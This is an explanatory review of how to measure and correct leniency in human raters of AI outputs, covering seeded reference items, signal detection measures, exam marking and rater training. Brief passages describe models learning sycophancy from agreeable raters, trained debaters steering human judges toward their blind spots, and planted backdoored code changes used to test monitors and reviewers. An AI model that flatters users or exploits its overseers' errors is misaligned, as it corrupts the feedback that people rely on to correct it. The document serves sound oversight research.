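# Correcting for Known Leniency in Human Evaluators of AI Outputs

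## What leniency is and when it can be corrected

Leniency is a rater's tendency to judge work more favourably than it deserves, and severity is the opposite tendency. Psychologists have long studied both in examiners who mark students and managers who appraise staff. Both now matter for artificial intelligence because developers depend on raters, the people who score, pass or compare what AI systems produce. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of training a system to behave as people prefer, from curating data to auditing the system.

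Three cases recur in the literature. In the first, a lenient grader passes work that should fail or scores it too high. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reanalyses scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. Most of the raters rarely used the low end of the 7-point scale and tended towards 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence.

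An annotator who favours agreement prefers answers that sound right or side with the user, and these judgments become training data. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable and confidence-inducing outputs even when these encourage them to rely on the system too much. A model trained on such preferences can learn to be sycophantic, that is, to endorse a user's view when it is wrong.

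An overconfident expert is surer of their verdicts than their record justifies. If an expert claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts and only 75 are right, their confidence is poorly calibrated, however good or bad the verdicts are.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, treats all of these as one problem, "systematic human error". Raters bring idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, and any of these can push a training signal in a consistent direction. The agenda explicitly assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it right away. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than the raters do, and more than any AI systems that may help them. The problem is then how to use the raters' judgments to train the model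 to produce good outputs rather than just outputs that raters like.

The assumption about expertise makes this harder than exam marking, where the examiner normally knows more than the candidate. It also makes reference marks scarce. A reference mark is a verdict we can treat as correct because it comes from a proof, a test, a planted error or an expert panel.

### A running example

Suppose a rater passes or fails 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good and 400 are bad. The rater passes 95% of the good ones (a sensitivity of 0.95) and fails 60% of the bad ones (a specificity of 0.60). The false acceptance rate, the share of bad outputs the rater passes, is therefore 0.40.

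| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Bad outputs | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The rater passes 73% of outputs when only 60% are good. About 22% of the passed outputs (160 of 730) are bad. The verdicts still provide a lot of information about which outputs are better, because 78% of passed outputs are good, compared with only 11% of failed ones.

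### Systematic and random error

A score can be written as the sum of the output's quality, the leniency all raters share, the leniency peculiar to this rater, and noise. Noise is random error that raises scores as often as it lowers them, so averaging several people's scores for the same output reduces it. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging also evens out the differences between lenient and harsh raters, but it doesn't reduce the leniency they share. If all 25 raters are one point too generous, their average is also one point too high.

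For pass and fail verdicts, averaging the pass rates of more raters like the one above still gives 73%. A majority vote can do better, but only to the extent that the raters make mistakes on different outputs. If their mistakes are independent, a vote of three would pass 35% of the bad outputs instead of 40%, and a vote of five would pass 32%. If every rater wrongly passes the same 160 outputs, the majority vote will pass them too.

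People and AI systems often seem to make mistakes on the same cases. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. When an AI system was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who had judged the case without seeing the AI's answer sided against the AI only 47% of the time.

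This limits how much two of the remedies on UK AISI's list of open questions can help: pooling several raters and giving more weight to confident ones. Pooling helps with noise, and weighting by confidence helps with shared error only if raters feel less sure when they are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, formalizes the distinction between noise and systematic error by modeling the human as a function that returns a random answer to each question. A procedure can overcome the randomness by repeating a question often enough, but where the human is systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions.

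### Three forms of leniency

Whether a correction is possible depends on the form that the leniency takes. The table gives four invented outputs, scored out of 10.

| Output | Deserved score | Constant shift (+2) | Squeeze (+4, capped at 10) | Bias towards fluency (+3 if fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fluent | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B, plain | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| C, fluent | 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| D, plain | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

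A constant shift in scores preserves the order of the outputs and the gaps between them, and anyone who knows the size of the shift can subtract it. This works only if the same shift applies to every output in the comparison. When lenient raters score some outputs and harsh raters score others, the order partly reflects who scored what. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found this problem in the news summaries. After they adjusted for individual raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback moved above the systems that had led on raw scores.

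A squeeze against the top of the scale removes differences between outputs that no later arithmetic can recover. Outputs C and D differ by two points in quality, but both get 10. The table also shows that a large enough shift can cause a squeeze on its own, because scores can't go past the top of the scale. The resulting agreement between raters can look like good rating. In the news summaries, pairs of raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. Weighted kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.50, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to how heavily the scores were skewed.

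The most troublesome form is a bias that depends on some feature of the output, because it changes how outputs rank against each other. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers took the density of an answer and its number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. One can correct for such a bias by measuring the feature, estimating how many points it adds to ratings, and subtracting them. But this risks overcorrecting. Fluent answers, for example, may actually be somewhat better on average, in which case subtracting their whole advantage also removes real differences in quality.

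### Separating leniency from discernment

Signal detection theory gives separate measures for how well a rater tells good items from bad and how readily they pass items. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to think about people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness.

The theory supposes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of some strength. Good outputs leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater passes whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The measure d' ("d prime") is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad outputs, in standard deviations. The measure c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative when the rater leans towards passing. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection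 theory measures*, give the formulas, in which the hit rate is the same thing as sensitivity:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For the rater in the running example, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253. So d' is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.90, and c is −½ (1.645 − 0.253), or about −0.70. The rater discerns quality fairly well, but their threshold is about 0.70 standard deviations below neutral.

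Simple accuracy mixes up sensitivity (d') and leniency (c). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares one person with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false acceptance rate of 0.16 with another whose rates are 0.98 and 0.50. With equal numbers of each kind of item, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Both have a d' of 2.0 and differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

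People who check AI outputs do not always lean towards passing them either. Berger and colleagues also studied people who had already answered a question when an AI system contradicted them. These people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right, and rejected it in 80% of cases when it was wrong. Treating these figures as a hit rate of 0.34 and a false acceptance rate of 0.20 gives a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. This is a crude calculation over many people and tasks, but it suggests that they were severe judges and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were probably influenced by having already committed to an answer, which most raters of AI outputs have not done.

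A low threshold is the easier fault to correct, provided that the raters gave graded scores. If the rater in the running example had the same d' of 1.90 but a neutral threshold, they would pass about 497 good outputs and 69 bad ones. The share of bad outputs among those passed would fall from 22% to 12%, but the rater would fail 103 good outputs instead of 30. With graded scores, one can make this change afterward by raising the score that counts as a pass. A scale with r levels has r − 1 possible thresholds, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, so a 7-point scale has six. A pass/fail scale has only one, which the rater has already applied, so the 570 good outputs and 160 bad ones that passed all have the same mark. A 7-point scale has nearly the same problem if almost every output gets a 7.

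### Forgiving a fault and missing it

A rater may pass a bad output because they noticed the fault and excused it, or because they missed it. A stricter rule, or a separate question about faults, can get a rater who noticed the fault to report it. A rater who missed it needs better evidence, more skill or more time.

Research on leniency in staff appraisal is mostly about raters who forgive poor performance. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, list explanations that go back more than half a century. Managers may fear that a poor rating will reflect badly on them, or that the employee will learn of it and resent them, or they may hope to gain influence by winning promotions for subordinates. Cheng and colleagues also mention Uber passengers who knowingly inflated drivers' ratings because a driver whose average fell below 4.6 out of 5 risked removal. Raters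 tend to be more lenient when ratings decide promotions or pay, according to *Examination of Performance Appraisal Behavior Structure*. A 2026 review, *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, describes a questionnaire that measures five motives (accuracy, avoiding conflict, coaching, encouragement and gaming the system), but cautions that measuring a motive does not show that it changes the ratings.

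Most of these motives depend on the rating affecting a person, so they usually don't apply to a chatbot's answer. They might still apply to an engineer who grades their own team's model, or to a contractor who thinks the client wants good news. The wish to avoid effort seems likely to apply more widely. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI system had suggested. When they had to correct any label they flagged as wrong, they let more errors through and also raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold for passing. Annotators with a favourable view of AI also let more errors through than those with a negative view.

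Missing the fault is probably the larger problem when the questions are harder for the rater than for the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers two-choice questions on law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75% of the questions, and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes per question checking online. On average, checking made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. The participants were lay people, so the result may not hold for experts, but it shows how checking can add confidence without adding much accuracy.

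One pair of error rates cannot show which kind of rater one has. A rater who notices the fault in 58% of bad outputs and fails those, and who passes 95% of everything else, has the same rates as the running example, 0.95 and 0.40. Raising this rater's threshold would not help, because the bad outputs they miss look to them just like good ones. The calculation of d' and c assumed instead that impressions follow two normal curves of equal width. This assumption can be tested with graded scores but, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, not with yes/no data.

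### Relative and absolute leniency

A rater's high average score may reflect leniency or good outputs. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) separated the two in a clinical examination for British physicians, where two examiners watched each encounter and marked it independently. Both examiners saw the same performance, so a consistent gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. Chains of such pairs (A with B, B with C) placed 1,259 examiners on one scale. Differences in leniency accounted for 12% of the variance in marks and differences between candidates for 87%. The examiners' share can be much larger, as in a test of communication skills cited in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, where examiners accounted for 44% of the variance and student ability for about 10%.

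These percentages describe how examiners differ from one another. They cannot show whether examiners as a group are too kind. The many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates output quality and rater severity together from overlapping ratings, makes the reason plain. In its simplest form, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* sets it out, the log-odds that an output gets one score rather than the score just below it are

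quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − difficulty of that step on the scale.

Predicted scores depend only on the difference between output quality and rater severity, so adding 1 to every output's quality and every rater's severity changes none of them. The ratings therefore fit good outputs with strict raters exactly as well as poor outputs with lenient raters. Analysts usually fix the level by convention, for instance by setting the average severity to zero. A rater who comes out as lenient in such an analysis is lenient compared with the other raters.

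The same ambiguity affects pass and fail verdicts. A flawless rater who sees 730 good outputs among 1,000 passes 730, just as the rater in the running example does. Telling the two apart requires outputs with reference marks, such as seeded items, which are slipped unannounced into the rater's normal work. The reference must itself be sound. Cheng and colleagues warn that measuring students' leniency against a professor's ratings brings in the professor's own bias, and an expert panel on AI outputs poses the same risk. Where no test or proof exists, the best available reference may be what a larger and more expert team concludes with more time. One reply to the UK AISI post made this point in answer to the objection that nobody could check the post's assumed rate of human error.

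### What the judgments are for

The right correction for lenient verdicts depends on how they will be used. Someone who wants only an average, such as the share of a model's outputs that are good, can use the two error rates to work back from 730 passes to 600 good outputs, without knowing which passes are mistakes. This works as long as the error rates hold for the outputs being judged.

Deciding on single outputs requires graded scores or a second look, because knowing that 22% of the passes are bad does not help anyone choose between two of them. The second look has a precedent in radiology. After researchers traced some disagreements over X-rays to different thresholds, radiologists were told to examine all images with a liberal criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. In the running example, reviewers would re-examine the 730 passes more strictly, which would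 help to the extent that they can see the faults.

Training a model on the judgments changes which errors matter. Developers often ask annotators to choose the better of two answers, then fit a reward model that learns to predict human judgments and scores new outputs during training. The comparison has no pass threshold, so leniency that raises both answers equally does not affect the result, but a preference for agreement favours one of the answers, and training then pushes the model to agree more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for tasks that are hard to supervise, because human approval does not indicate correctness.

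Training also changes the outputs people judge. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this point about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. People may be wrong on only a small fraction of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer mostly towards those questions. Similarly, a specificity of 0.60 measured on last month's outputs may be too high for a model that has since trained on the rater's verdicts.

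## Measuring the direction and size of the bias

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity come from comparing a rater's verdicts with reference marks on the same outputs. The procedure is simple to describe:

1. Collect outputs like those the raters normally see, covering every task type and the whole range of quality, and settle a reference mark for each.
2. Slip these items unannounced into the raters' normal work, with the same layout, instructions and time pressure as everything else.
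3. For each rater, work out the share of good seeded items they passed (sensitivity) and the share of bad ones they failed (specificity).
4. Repeat the calculation for each task type and quality level, and again whenever the work changes.

The breakdown in step 4 matters because a single error rate depends on which bad outputs are in the reference set. Suppose a rater passes 10% of outputs with obvious faults and 70% of outputs with subtle ones. A reference set with equal numbers of each gives a false acceptance rate of 40%. If three-quarters of the faulty outputs in normal work have subtle faults, the true rate is 55%.

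The proportion of good to bad items matters less, since sensitivity depends only on the good ones and specificity only on the bad ones. One can therefore seed more bad items than normal work contains to measure specificity more precisely. But raters who suddenly see many bad outputs may guess that they are being tested, or may change their standards.

### How many items it takes

An estimate of an error rate p from n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the rater in the running example, whose false acceptance rate is 0.40, this gives:

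| Bad items seeded | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

If 5% of the rater's 1,000 outputs were seeded items, there would be 50 of them. If 40% of those were bad, as is usual, only 20 could be used to estimate the false acceptance rate, which is hardly enough to distinguish a fairly strict rater from one who passes most bad outputs. Comparing raters takes even more data. With 100 bad items each, the difference between two such raters' estimated rates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

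Pooling all raters' verdicts gives a better estimate of their shared leniency, but mainly if the raters judge different items. If 20 raters all judge the same 20 bad outputs, the 400 verdicts show how raters treat those 20 outputs but are much weaker evidence of how they treat others.

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), people checked an AI grader's verdicts on 100 proofs in each of six subjects. The grader's false acceptance rate was 9.8% in abstract algebra (95% interval 4.2% to 17.6%) and 6.8% in mathematical analysis (2.4% to 13.4%). These intervals are too wide to tell in which of the two subjects the grader was more lenient.

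### Where reference marks come from

Proofs and tests depend least on anyone's opinion, but they can still mislead. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that a computer-checked proof confirms the statement that someone wrote in formal language. That statement may differ from what they meant. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), a few participants formalized the wrong statement and then proved it correctly.

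Software tests can be too lenient because they miss faults that nobody thought to test for. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment in which newly generated tests raised 16 discrepancies among 257 patches labeled "correct". Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change and may reject other valid solutions. *Decided or Open?* (2026) found five configurations in an archive of repair results where more than 10% of the copies of the developer's own fix were recorded as failures.

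Such errors distort the measured leniency. Suppose 10 of 100 "bad" reference items are actually good, because a test was too strict. The rater in the running example would pass about 9.5 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 truly bad ones, so the measured false acceptance rate would be 0.455 instead of 0.40. Tests that are too weak put bad items among the good ones, and a rater who rightly fails them looks harsh.

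Planting an error in a good output gives a trustworthy mark, since someone knows exactly what is wrong. But planted errors may not be as hard to spot as natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions, so a reference set without omissions would have overstated these reviewers' ability to catch errors. Litvak acknowledges that we don't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that AI systems probably make errors that do not resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. It therefore seems safer to plant copies of faults that reviewers have found in real AI outputs than to invent errors that look human.

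Another source of marks is what happens to the outputs later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects that surface in AI-generated research and code, along with whether a person reviewed the work, how severe each defect was and how long it took to discover. These marks are realistic but slow to arrive, and an output with an undiscovered fault counts as good. They are also usually missing for outputs that the rater failed, since nobody uses those. In the running example, perfect follow-up of the 730 passed outputs would reveal the 160 bad ones, but calculating specificity also requires knowing that 240 of the failed outputs were bad.

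Expert panels can judge almost anything, including qualities that tests don't measure, but experts also take shortcuts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists graded AI-written reviews of research papers. One accepted a criticism but admitted they hadn't gone through all the code, and another reported using an AI coding tool to check whether a criticism was valid.

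### Seeding in English exams

English exam boards use seeding on a very large scale. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, describes the process. Before marking starts, senior examiners select student answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The marking software then feeds these answers to examiners at unpredictable intervals, typically as about 5% of their work. Examiners who stray too far from the definitive marks may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most boards still use seeding for on-screen marking, and they may also recheck and correct the earlier marks of examiners who stray.

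Rhead and colleagues had data on about 11.8 million seeded items from four boards. In physics in 2015, examiners matched the definitive mark on 94.7% of seeded items, were too generous on 2.6% and too harsh on 2.7%. This is good evidence that physics marking was neither lenient nor harsh overall relative to the senior examiners. But physics questions are mostly short and have objectively correct answers, so this result is a poor guide to grading long chatbot replies.

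A second Ofqual project, reported by Holmes, Morin and colleagues in *Marking consistency studies*, also covered essay subjects. For each of 23 exam papers, up to eight examiners marked the same 100 scripts, and their marks were compared with those of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. On average, the examiners were more lenient than the principal examiner by 2.0% of the paper's total marks, and team leaders were no closer to the principal examiner than ordinary examiners were. But the differences varied widely. In GCSE English literature, examiners were 7.0% more generous than the principal examiner at one board and 6.3% harsher at another, so subtracting 2% from everyone's marks would have moved the second board's marks further from the principal examiner's.

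The two projects also suggest that seeded items can make raters look more consistent than they are. For papers in both datasets, the spread of examiners' marks around the reference was 5.2% of the total on seeded items and 7.1% on the randomly chosen scripts. Holmes and colleagues attribute this partly to boards rarely choosing ambiguous answers as seeds. Examiners may also have taken less care when no student's grade was at stake. Rhead and colleagues recommend choosing seeds from the whole mark range, including zero and full marks. They also warn that examiners who get feedback on a seeded item may remember its mark if they see it again.

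The procedure should carry over to AI outputs better than the numbers do. An exam board can seed many answers to the same question, all with one mark scheme, whereas a rater of AI outputs may face a different task each time. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, in the work that AI agents do inside AI companies, and counting how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They cite as precedents US airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. As of November 2026, they knew of no published test of this kind on human reviewers at AI companies. They also think such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people behave differently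 when they suspect a test.

### How people do on AI outputs

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that raters miss more factual errors when a text sounds sure of itself. The researchers told language models of the time to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers who marked the outputs for errors. They also annotated 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers' rate of marking factual errors was lower than the researchers' by 5.3 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16.2 points for ordinary ones and 22.3 points for assertive ones. The researchers knew what they were testing for and say that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

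More recent studies also mostly find leniency. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions (lines of code that check a program's result) correctly described what a function does. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a false acceptance rate of 0.51. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. These rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3. The programmers leaned somewhat towards passing, but the larger problem was that they could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make subtler mistakes.

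With summaries, people seem to forgive a few errors if the rest is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four benchmarks in which a single unsupported sentence is supposed to make a summary fail. In 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the benchmark, each of five AI judges flagged at least one sentence. A person then checked a sample of the sentences that all five judges had flagged and confirmed that 50% to 89% were unsupported. This check could only find leniency, because it left out the summaries that people had failed.

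In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI grader's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had planted errors by secretly changing some of those scores by two to four points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point changes, 41% of the three-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes, so the measured error rate depends heavily on the size of the planted errors. They caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than too low (40%), but with only 9 and 17 such items respectively, the difference may be due to chance.

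Comparing human graders with an AI judge gives weaker evidence of bias than comparing them with verified truth. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers in front of them. They passed an answer that the AI judge failed in 10.8% of cases, and failed one that it passed in 0.9%. The human graders were more lenient than the AI, but they may have been right, since the AI sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

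Raters can also be too harsh. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review code changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. At face value, that is a sensitivity of 0.68, far below the 0.95 in the running example. This may overstate their harshness, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, the issues were old, and the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Still, asking them to be stricter on the assumption that reviewers are lenient would probably have made their verdicts worse.

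The direction of the bias can also depend on what counts as good. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for the 68% figure. This gap means the maintainers are severe if the tests supply the reference marks, or that the tests are lenient if the maintainers supply them. Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, which the tests did not measure, so one has to decide whether quality matters before asking which judgments are biased.

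### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Agreement between raters is much easier to measure than error, but raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Holmes and colleagues report that examiners' marks on one AS-level history paper averaged 11.2% above the principal examiner's but were within 0.4% of the group's median. Anyone who used the median as the reference would have seen almost no leniency. Similarly, all 12 experts in the teaching video study initially accepted a video's incorrect account of when DNA replicates during cell division, an error the AI grader caught.

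Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that common working conditions could shift many annotators in the same direction. For example, annotators who spend long hours on distressing material might start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgments comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, the shift is 0.03, and collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't reduce it.

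Shared conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in groups of n and their judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent annotators is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, this is about 48. The correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't change the 0.03 shift. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured ρ for annotators who compare AI outputs, and the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

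Developers often check a reward model by testing how well it predicts human judgments held back from training. If those judgments came from the same annotators under the same conditions, a model that has learned the bias will score well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing model outputs instead. Their audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early a reply offers validation and how often it suggests practical steps. Heavy validation on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones would fit the hypothesis, though a company's deliberate choice to make its model comforting could produce the same pattern.

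Whoever runs the annotation could test the idea more directly by seeding comparable items at the start and end of shifts, and before and after periods of distressing material, to see whether error rates change.

### When the expert panel is lenient

Seeding has the same weakness as agreement if the panel that sets the reference marks shares the raters' leniency. Suppose a panel passes all 600 good outputs in the running example, plus 40 of the 400 bad ones. The reference set then has 640 outputs marked good and 360 marked bad.

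If the rater also passes all 40 of those outputs, they appear to have passed only 120 of the 360 bad ones. Their measured false acceptance rate is then 0.33, which makes them look stricter than they are. If the rater instead passes 16 of the 40, the same proportion as for other bad outputs, the measured rate stays at the correct 0.40. But the rater then seems to have wrongly failed 24 good outputs, and their measured sensitivity drops from 0.95 to 0.92. A panel with the same training, time and evidence as the raters is likely to be closer to the first case.

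Comparing raters with the panel does not show which of them is wrong. Holmes and colleagues could not rule out that the principal examiners' own standards had drifted in the months since the original marking. One check is to seed the panel's work too, with outputs whose marks come from tests or planted errors. Another is to re-examine any item on which most raters agree on a mark that differs from the panel's. Rhead and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that the definitive mark may be wrong, but the raters could equally all be too lenient, so resolving the disagreement takes new evidence rather than a majority vote.

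AI systems can help find faults that a panel has missed, as they did with the formal theorem statements and the summaries. People still need to verify what the AI flags, since half of the flagged sentences checked in one summary benchmark were fine or unclear. It also helps if panel members record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's comments. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the researcher who set the reference marks had read the AI grader's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against those marks, but 0.85 points against the consensus of experts who had not seen its comments. The comments may have made the reference marks more accurate or pulled them towards the AI's view, and the data cannot show which.

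## Training raters and giving them feedback

The most direct remedy for lenient raters is to train them. Rater error training warns raters about common errors, such as leniency. Frame-of-reference training teaches them the scoring standard by having them score examples, then telling them what scores the examples deserved and why.

Suppose a trainee gives a chatbot reply 6 out of 7 for factual accuracy, even though it cites a study that doesn't exist. In error training, the trainer might point out that most of the trainee's scores are 6s and 7s, and suggest using more of the scale. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer might explain that a reply with an invented source deserves no more than a 3.

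### Comparing the two kinds of training

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested error training and a form of frame-of-reference training, which Pulakos called accuracy training, on 108 undergraduates. One group received error training, one received accuracy training, one received a mixture of the two, and one received no training. The students rated videos of managers talking with a problem subordinate, using 7-point scales for five criteria. Fourteen experts supplied the reference ratings.

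Each program lasted about 90 minutes and had students score the same two practice videos. In error training, the students compared their scores on a flipchart, and the trainer discussed leniency and other errors. In accuracy training, the trainer first went through each criterion and the behavior that matched each score, then told the students how accurate their practice scores were. The students then rated six new videos.

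| Training | Average distance from reference marks | Correlation with reference marks | Average leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Distance and leniency are in points on the 7-point scale. The correlations are approximate, because Pulakos averaged them on a transformed scale.

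Accuracy training brought scores closer to the reference marks and removed almost all of the leniency. Error training had no significant effect on either. The correlation is the closest of the three measures to useful signal, because it shows how well students told better managers from worse ones, however generous they were overall. On this measure error training did beat no training, but the mixture was significantly worse than accuracy training alone. (The mixture also did worse on distance, but that difference could be due to chance.)

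One possible reason is that the mixed group had to absorb twice as much in the same 90 minutes. Another is that the warnings distracted them from the managers' behavior. Several students said they had spread out their scores to avoid errors, though they would have preferred to rate a manager more evenly. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Accuracy training improved accuracy on only three of the five criteria. Pulakos suggests that these three had more concrete descriptions. For example, a manager could earn top marks for developing the subordinate by setting specific days to discuss progress, whereas top marks for rapport called for discussing problems in a "warm and supportive manner". She had also dropped two other criteria after students in a pilot struggled to tell their levels apart. Training raters to judge the "helpfulness" or "tone" of AI outputs may therefore achieve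 little until someone defines what each score means.

Training should also match the raters' task. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984), a follow-up with 144 students, compared training in judging how good a behavior is with training in noticing and counting behaviors. Both kinds helped students who rated quality on a scale, but training in judging quality helped more. Only training in noticing and counting helped students who reported how often specific behaviors occurred. By analogy, raters who list the unsupported claims in an answer probably need practice at finding them more than a discussion of what a 3 or a 5 means.

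### How well the result holds up

Earlier work had already cast doubt on warnings. As Pulakos recounts, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that error training reduced typical rating errors but did not make ratings more accurate. One explanation is that trainees learn to give lower, more varied scores whether or not the work deserves them.

The evidence for frame-of-reference training is much broader than one experiment. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of training and their effects on leniency, accuracy and two other outcomes. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with over four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The improvement was greatest on differential accuracy, the kind of correlation shown in the table above. This is encouraging because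 subtracting a lenient rater's excess points cannot improve that correlation.

In most of this research, people rate other people's performance at work, and the raters are often students watching short videos. Pulakos's students all judged the same kind of conversation soon after their training. Raters of AI outputs may move from medical advice to computer code in an hour, and they are unlikely to learn the standard for one from examples of the other. Training also does not always correct leniency, since the raters who rarely used the low end of the scale for news summaries had been trained.

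Frame-of-reference training can also spread a bias. If the panel that sets the reference marks is too lenient, trainees will learn to be lenient too, and their measured errors will fall as they do.

### Why lower scores are not proof of better judgment

A drop in scores after training is not good evidence that raters have become more accurate. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and compared measures of rater error, including leniency, with measures of how accurate the ratings were. The average correlation was 0.05, and the 90th percentile of their estimated distribution was only 0.11. Murphy and Balzer recommend against using error measures as an indirect sign of accuracy.

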